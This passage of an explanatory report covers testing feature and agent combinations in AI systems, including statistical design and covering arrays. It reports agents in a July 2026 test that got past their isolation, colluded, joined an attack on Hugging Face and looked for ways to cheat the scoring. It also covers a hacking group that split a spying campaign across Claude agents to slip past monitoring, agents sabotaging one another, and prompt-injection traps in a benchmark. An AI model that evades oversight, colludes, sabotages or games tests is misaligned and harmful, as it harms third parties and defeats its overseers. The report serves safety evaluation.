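Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, so each task has four scores: one for a single agent and one for a team, with both the older and the newer model. The table shows how much working in a team changed the scores.

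| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Treatment of suspected sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

In consulting, the interaction contrast for ethics is −0.045 − (−0.483) = +0.438. With the newer model, teamwork made the system only slightly less ethical, but it also lost most of its business advantage. The sepsis task, in which a program must decide whom to treat within a budget, followed the same pattern.

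On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, 0.213, so the gap between them did not shrink. A developer who tested only the single agent would have seen a real improvement and might have wrongly assumed that the gap had closed too.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, but this is not clearly a success, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the required format.

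### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to keep apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them.

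METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The ability to communicate therefore seems to have made the agents more dangerous.

The incident can't show how much more dangerous communication made the agents, because nobody ran the same agents under the same conditions without it. METR analysed only agents that had used the message board, so its data don't show how the rest behaved. METR also had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

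The agents were also not clearly safe on their own. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they found one another while looking for a way to cheat. This case would not count as a compositional failure under Zhang and colleagues' eligibility rule.

Other circumstances contributed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

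In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members. Some agents in the July incident cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But Anderson notes that they may have been easy to persuade because they were already misbehaving, and that it is unclear how strongly such behaviour spreads.

Another of Anderson's examples fits the idea of safe parts more closely. In 2025, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not recognise that the tasks together formed a spying campaign. Unlike in the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied, an attacker created this combination.

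### Connections and models

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They argue that the safety of a group of agents depends mainly on its "topology", meaning who reads whose messages, in what order, and who makes the final decision. In their view, a better model changes how severe the resulting problems are, but not what kind of problems they are.

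The evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents running on the same model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, they assessed each application in turn, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders. In the other, they assessed it separately and a fifth agent made the decision.

With a model of 3 billion parameters, the share of approved applications ranged from 67 to more than 95 per cent, depending on the order. Elsewhere the paper gives this range as 59 points, and it gives the range for larger models as both 14 and more than 21 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the share varied even though the agents and applications stayed the same, which is good evidence that order matters. Separate assessments necessarily removed the variation, since they have no order to change.

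The same experiment also shows that the choice of model matters, even when the connections between agents stay the same. When the agents worked separately, Llama 3B approved 95 per cent of applicants with poor credit and all of those with good credit, which made the system nearly useless for judging risk. Llama 70B distinguished between the two groups better, approving 75 per cent of applicants with poor credit and 90 per cent of those with good credit. Bajaj and colleagues attribute Llama 3B's result to its limited ability.

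In the Anthropic study, Shen and colleagues tested the claim more directly by varying the hierarchy, size, roles and email connections of 90 consulting teams. None of these changes had a strong effect on the ethical gap, but replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed it. Connecting agents still mattered with Opus 4.1, because moving from one agent to a team produced the gap.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar mixture. Three copies of a model had to translate the same program into three different programming languages, at first without knowing about one another. With Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. The setting was identical, so the difference came from the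 models. But agents on every model sabotaged one another's work before any truce, which an agent working alone could not have done.

The harness can also affect safety in a system with only one agent. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) combined four harnesses with five models and ran each of the 20 pairings on 328 office tasks. Every task contained a trap, such as a misleading instruction in a file, a web page or a stored memory. The agents did something unsafe in 68 per cent of the 6,560 runs and still completed the task in 97 per cent of those.

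Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how a harness and a model work together, not on either alone. To compare pairings, they counted only the runs in which the agent had demonstrably met the trap or defended against it. Between 58 and 94 per cent of those runs were unsafe, depending on the pairing. OpenClaw was the safest harness for three of the models and Hermes for the other two.

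Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest share of unsafe runs in all four harnesses, from 58.0 per cent in OpenClaw to 63.9 per cent in Codex. Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once per pairing, so a gap of six points between two harnesses could partly be chance. Testing the five models in any one of these harnesses would have identified the safest model for the other three. But the safest harness varied by model, and OpenClaw, the safest for Qwen3.7-Plus, was not the safest for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

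## How to test combinations

A developer who tests the bare model and then each of ten features on its own sees 11 of the 1,024 possible systems. The case for testing combinations as well has three premises:

- A system's score depends on the whole set of active features, because they share a context window or a set of parameters.
- Testing k features one at a time covers k + 1 of the 2^k possible sets.
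- Some interactions are large enough to change which set is best.

If these premises hold, testing features separately can lead a developer to choose the wrong system. Few people would dispute the arithmetic or that a system's performance depends on its whole set of features, so the argument depends on how large the interactions are. Its conclusion is also modest, since it leaves open how often separate tests mislead developers.

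If the features didn't interact, the 11 runs would be enough, because the score of any set would be the bare score plus each feature's separate gain. A full description of the interactions also needs a number for each of the 45 pairs, each of the 120 triples and every larger group, which brings the total to 1,024 numbers.

### If effects mostly add up

Liu's additive model explained 91.6 per cent of the variance among 32 combinations, but this is weaker support for one-at-a-time testing than it seems, because Liu estimated the model's coefficients from all 32 scores. A developer who tests five components separately has only six scores, one for the baseline and one for each component.

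Those six scores would have given a poor forecast. In Liu's first run on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.047 with no components. Adding up the separate effects of tools, structured reasoning, memory, reflection and planning gives

0.047 + 0.237 + 0.052 + 0.028 + 0.003 − 0.037 = 0.330

The full system scored 0.210. A developer who dropped planning because it lowered the score when tested alone would have expected the other four components to score 0.367 together, but they scored 0.213. Some of this gap is probably chance, because the forecast accumulates the errors of six noisy scores, and the missing Finish command distorts the scores without tools. Still, even when an additive model fits well on average, predictions from separate tests can be badly wrong for the system a developer wants to release.

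A developer who has measured each feature's gain separately can check for interactions with one extra run, by comparing the full system's gain with the sum of the separate gains. A large shortfall suggests interaction or noise, and a repeat run can help tell them apart. A close match doesn't rule out interactions, because one pair of features may gain 8 points more than their separate gains predict while another pair gains 8 fewer.

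Liu offers a second argument against adding components one by one. A score is "submodular" if a component never helps a larger set more than it helps a smaller set contained in it. Under this condition, a component that fails to help a small system won't help a larger one built from it. Liu made all 325 comparisons and found that 183 of them, or 56.3 per cent, broke the rule. But purely additive effects with random noise would break it about half the time, which is within Liu's 95 per cent interval of 43 to 66 per cent. Liu doesn't claim that the rate differs from chance, and the count is no evidence against additivity.

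### If stronger models outgrow the problem

Several losses described earlier shrank or vanished in stronger models, and others did not. A recent result shows how much the surrounding system can still matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, according to results from ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and cost $4,100. In the standard harness, the model scored 70.3 per cent and cost $24,200.

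According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the adapted one to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol by 15.4 points in the standard harness, but by only 1.8 points in the adapted one.

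This shows that the harness still matters for a leading model, but not that features interfere, because the adapted harness adds features and the score goes up. The comparison also changes two things at once, as does OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and old messages summarised, it scored 38.3 per cent. Those are the scores with neither setting and with both. If retaining reasoning alone had scored 42 per cent, adding summaries would have lowered the score by almost 4 points, and that drop would not be visible from these two scores.

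ARC Prize also ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. Its table includes a level called "none", although OpenAI's list of levels for this model starts at "low".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
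| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Increasing reasoning from none to the maximum added 27.5 points in the standard harness and 1.9 in the adapted one. The interaction contrast is −25.6 points, but the adapted harness left at most 3.3 points to gain, so the negative contrast reflects redundancy near the ceiling, not a loss.

More surprisingly, low-effort reasoning halved the score in the standard harness but did no harm in the adapted one. The model may have moved useful thoughts from its notes, which the standard harness keeps, into hidden reasoning, which it discards. This is a guess, because ARC Prize gives only one score per setting and doesn't explain the drop. A developer who tested low effort only in the standard harness would have rejected it, but that conclusion would not have applied to the adapted harness.

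Systems built on strong models therefore still need to be tested as a whole. Stronger models may well lose less performance from unnecessary features, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are consistent with that.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize initially defended using only the standard harness, arguing that provider-specific settings would make comparisons unfair. ARC Prize has published both scores since September.

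### If the developer tests the finished system anyway

Another reply is that separate tests don't matter much, because a careful developer also tests the finished system, with all its interactions. Testing the finished system is indispensable, and it matters more than any test of a part when deciding whether to release the system.

But one score can't show whether a smaller system would do better, as in the invented example with search and reasoning. Testing the system with each feature removed in turn helps, but it misses improvements that require removing two at once. For example, a planning instruction and a tool that checks the plan may each be useless without the other. Removing just one would then make the system worse, even if it would do best with neither.

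Rare failures are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues object that a test of a whole harness covers only the interactions that its runs trigger. In their bank example, hundreds of test runs could include both the new account and Bob's new access without revealing the fault, which would appear only when Bob made a request that involved the account.

The finished system may also not exist yet when the developer runs the tests. The maker of an extension can't know which 14 others a user will install next to it.

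### Designs for ten features

A test plan has to balance the number of configurations to run against which effects the results can tell apart. The table compares six plans for testing ten features that can each be on or off.

| Plan | Configurations | What the scores can show |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array for pairs | 6 | Definite failures caused by any pair of settings |
| One at a time | 11 | The effect of each feature on the bare model |
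| Small fractional design | 32 | The average effect of each feature |
| All single features and pairs | 56 | The four scores for every pair, with the other eight features off |
| Large fractional design | 128 | The average effect of each feature and the average interaction of each pair |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every interaction |

With 100 questions per configuration, the full factorial needs 102,400 answers. That is affordable for short questions and a cheap model, but hardly affordable for agents that spend an hour on each task.

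Microsoft recommends adding extensions one at a time, in a single order. The developer measures the score with no extensions, then with A, then with A and B, then with all three. If the score drops when C is added, the developer also tests A with C, B with C, and C alone. These runs cover seven of the eight possible sets, all but B alone, so for three extensions the plan is almost a full factorial. With ten extensions, it covers a far smaller share of the possible sets, and the results depend on the order in which the developer adds them. A conflict between A and C may also go unnoticed if B raises the score enough to hide it.

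Microsoft uses the follow-up runs to separate two causes. If C helps alone but does harm next to A, the two conflict, and the fix is to rewrite their text. If C does harm whenever the total number of extensions passes some limit, the context window is too crowded, and the fix is to shorten the extensions. Testing with neutral filler of the same length would separate the causes more directly.

A fractional design runs a carefully chosen part of the full factorial. Suppose the system with search and reasoning gets a third feature, C, that has no effect at all. A half-size design could run four of the eight configurations:

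| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Search only | 62 |
| Reasoning only | 60 |
| C only | 50 |
| All three | 55 |

The estimated effect of C is the average score with it minus the average score without it:

(50 + 55) / 2 − (62 + 60) / 2 = −8.5

C seems to lower the score by 8.5 points, although it does nothing. That is half of −17, the interaction contrast between search and reasoning. In these four runs, C is on exactly when search and reasoning are either both on or both off. The effect of C is therefore aliased with that interaction, meaning that no analysis of these runs can separate the two.

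When a larger fraction of the configurations is tested, the effects that remain confused with each other are less likely to matter. With 32 configurations, a design can keep the effects of all ten features separate from one another and from every pair interaction. But 32 scores yield only 31 independent comparisons. Ten of these are used for the single features, which leaves at most 21 for the 45 pairs, so a low value might come from any of several pairs. With 128 configurations, each pair's effect can be estimated separately, although the estimate may still include a three-way interaction. The 18 unsafe triples that Zhang and colleagues found, in which every pair was safe, show that such interactions exist.

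Fractional designs use answers efficiently because every configuration contributes to every estimate. With 32 configurations, a feature's effect is estimated by comparing the average of 16 scores with it to the average of 16 without it, whereas a one-at-a-time test compares only two scores. But the estimate is then an average over configurations that may be of no use to anyone. Half of Liu's combinations had no tools and scored near zero, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to a component's effect in a working agent. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping essential features on in every configuration and varying only the others.

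### Covering arrays

Six configurations are enough to test every pair among ten features in all four settings: both on, both off, and each on without the other. The following set does this, with the features labelled A to J.

| Configuration | Features that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Each feature is on in configuration 1 and in exactly two of the other five, and no two features have the same two. All 45 pairs are therefore tested in all four on/off combinations. For example, D and H are both on in configuration 1, D is on without H in 2 and 6, H is on without D in 4 and 5, and both are off in 3. Every pair has at least one configuration with both features off, because two features can be on in at most four of configurations 2 to 6.

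Software engineers developed these arrays to find faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing either setting alone would have missed the fault.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, argued that a modest number of tests can sometimes be as good as testing everything. In several kinds of software, failures came from combinations of relatively few conditions. If no fault needs more than n settings to trigger it, a test set that contains every combination of n settings will trigger every fault. This holds only if each setting has few possible values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences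 of events.

Most failures involved one or two settings, and progressively fewer involved three or more, according to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016). NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, lists medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database among the systems behind this research. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures, in thousands of reports, involved no more than six settings. Testing every pair of settings is not always enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which it would have revealed 50 to 97 per cent of faults. Just 12 configurations can cover every combination of settings for any three of ten features, and NIST has a program that generates such sets of configurations for combinations of two to six settings.

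Language-model agents meet only some of Kuhn's conditions. Features that are on or off have few values, but an agent's behaviour depends on long sequences of events, because every tool result changes the text the model reads next. Its failures are also often probabilistic, whereas the faulty device failed every time the two settings coincided.

A covering array works well for failures that happen every time. Suppose D and H are tools with the same name, so the model provider rejects any request that contains both. Configuration 1 then fails on every question, and the other five run normally. This rules out the 30 of the 45 pairs that also appear in one of the smaller configurations, leaving 15 possible causes. A few more runs with some of the ten features switched off will identify the pair.

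The same array is almost useless for detecting a small loss of accuracy. If D and H together lower accuracy by 5 points, only the score in configuration 1 drops, and that configuration differs from every other in at least six features. A low score there could come from any of those features or from some other pair. Asking more questions in each configuration would not help, because six scores can't determine even the ten features' separate effects, let alone their 45 pairwise interactions.

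### How many questions

A small interaction is also hard to measure when the design is right. The number of questions per configuration, or cell, depends on how large an effect the developer wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the size of the effect, and V is the sum of the variances of a single answer in the cells under comparison. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of size d. An answer that is right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 when accuracy is near 50 per cent.

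A simple difference between two systems involves two cells, so V is 0.5. An interaction contrast involves four, so V is 1. For an effect of 5 points, d is 0.05:

- Simple difference: 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,568 questions per cell
- Interaction contrast: 7.84 × 1 / 0.0025 = 3,136 questions per cell

Testing an interaction takes twice as many cells as testing a difference between two cells, and twice as many questions per cell, so it needs 12,544 answers instead of 3,136. With 100 questions per cell, the smallest effect a test can detect this reliably is about 20 points for a difference and 28 for an interaction. Many published experiments on interference have roughly 100 questions per cell.

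These figures assume different questions in every cell. Reusing the same questions lowers both numbers, because hard questions then lower the scores in every cell alike and their difficulty cancels out. Suppose a feature corrects 12.5 per cent of the answers and spoils 7.5 per cent, for a net gain of 5 points. Only these 20 per cent of questions contribute to the variance, which falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. The developer then needs about 620 questions instead of 1,568.

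To measure the interaction, the developer computes the contrast for each question. If it is +1 for 12.5 per cent of the questions, −1 for 17.5 per cent and zero for the rest, about 930 questions are enough. The saving depends on how often the answers change, which a small pilot can estimate. Running the same question several times reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but it doesn't replace new questions.

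A developer who only has to decide whether to switch off a feature can often avoid the more demanding full contrast, which is necessary only for measuring how strongly the features interact. Whether to switch off a feature depends on whether the pair scores below the better single feature, which is a simple difference between two scores. To claim a joint loss, the developer must also show that each feature helps alone, which takes two more simple differences.

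Safety tests need a different calculation, since a single violation may be enough to reject a combination. If a combination misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs, 29 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If it misbehaves in 1 per cent, the same chance requires 299 runs. One clean run of each combination is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

### Choosing suspect pairs

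Measuring the interaction of all 45 pairs at the 5-point level, with separate questions for each of the 56 configurations, would take more than 175,000 answers. It would also produce about two false alarms even if no features interacted, because 5 per cent of 45 is 2.25. A developer therefore needs a way to choose which pairs to test.

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards in the interactions between parts. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts one that is common in aviation, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Its example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, with separate tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to the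 colleague reveals the reason.

The analysis works backwards from what people could lose:

- List everyone the agent affects. Here they are the user and the other people invited to events.
- Write down what each of them values. The user wants privacy, and the others want to hear about changes in time.
- Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information.
- Find the behaviour that could cause it, such as copying details from the calendar into an email.
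- Decide which losses are serious enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.

This identifies the tool that reads the calendar and the tool that sends email as the suspect pair. Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules, which a separate program enforces before each tool call. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or make the agent ask first.

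The rules can also interfere with each other. Doshi and colleagues mention the cautious option of blocking every email after the agent has listed the events, but another of their rules requires an email to each attendee after every change. An agent that followed both could not list the events, find a conflict and then move a meeting. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email would serve the aims of both rules.

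Doshi and colleagues checked their approach in a formal model, using software that searches all sequences of steps up to a certain length. The software found leaks only when the rules were absent, and useful sequences were still possible with the rules in place. They haven't yet tried the approach on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on every tool correctly labeling its data as private or public, which is doubtful for tools from strangers.

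The same way of thinking can find pairs that threaten accuracy. The experiments in earlier sections suggest looking for features that

- do the same job or have similar descriptions;
- give conflicting instructions or worked examples;
- draw on the same limited supply of steps or output tokens;
- discourage something that another feature depends on, as the calculator prompt discouraged written reasoning.

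Such an analysis finds only the hazards that somebody thinks of. Adding a covering array takes little work and tests every pair of features, including pairs nobody suspected, but it will catch only the blatant failures.

### A decision procedure

A developer with ten features can combine these methods as follows.

1. Run the six configurations of the covering array on a few dozen tasks and repair anything that fails outright. Then use the hazard analysis to choose a handful of suspect pairs. If there are five pairs among six features, 12 configurations provide all the four-cell tests: one with everything on, six with one feature off and five with a pair off.

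2. Test each suspect pair in all four cells, on the same questions and with the other features set as they will be in the released system. Record accuracy, safety violations and cost separately. Include ordinary questions that need neither feature, since several of the largest losses in earlier sections occurred on those. For safety, inspect what the agent did as well as its final answer, and repeat the runs.

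3. Choose an action from the pattern of the scores:

| Pattern | Action |
|---|---|
| The pair scores best | Keep both if the extra gain is worth the cost |
| One feature lowers the score with and without the other | Drop that feature |
| Each helps alone, but the pair scores below the better one | Keep the better one, or route requests between them |
| Unsafe behaviour appears only with both | Block the combination or require the user's approval, even if accuracy is highest |

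4. Confirm the chosen system on questions that played no part in the choice. The highest of several scores is usually high partly by luck. If four systems were equally good, with a true accuracy of 50 per cent and 100 separate questions each, the best would score about 55 on average. Fresh questions remove this bias.

5. Retest after any change of model or harness.

Routing means switching on a feature only for the requests that benefit from it. Suppose half the questions for the invented system are factual and half are arithmetic. Search alone scores 80 on the factual questions and 44 on the arithmetic, for an average of 62. Reasoning alone scores 55 and 65, for an average of 60. A perfect router would send each question to the better feature for its type and score 72.5, compared with 55 for the system with both features on. A router that chose correctly 90 per cent of the time would score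 70.2, and any router that was right more than about 54 per cent of the time would beat search alone.

Real routers are harder to build, because the harmful feature may differ from question to question. Liu examined 19 HotpotQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with tools alone but failed with all five components. Planning disrupted 84 per cent of them, memory and reflection 68 per cent each, and structured reasoning 58 per cent. For 13 of them, at least one component was safe to add while another was not. Some of these failures must be due to chance, because Liu selected questions that the full system had failed. A router trained on such data could easily learn noise, so it also needs testing on new questions.

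If a developer can't test every risky pair in advance, the harness can check combinations while the agent runs. Zhang and colleagues' monitor records which groups of memories, instructions and tools could interact dangerously, and inspects an action only when every member of a group is active. It inspected between 20 and 34 per cent of the actions the agents proposed.

Retesting is the step developers are most likely to skip, because the number of combinations keeps growing. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a harness with ten memories, ten instructions and ten tools has 1,300 combinations of two or three items of different kinds, and one new tool adds another 120. Microsoft points out that the surroundings also change even if the developer does nothing, as other extensions get new descriptions and harnesses change how they rank tools. After a small update, the developer can reasonably repeat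 only the four-cell tests that involve the changed part, along with a test of the whole system. After a change of model or harness, the developer should repeat all the four-cell tests and the whole-system test, because such a change can alter the effect of any feature, as the scores for low reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.
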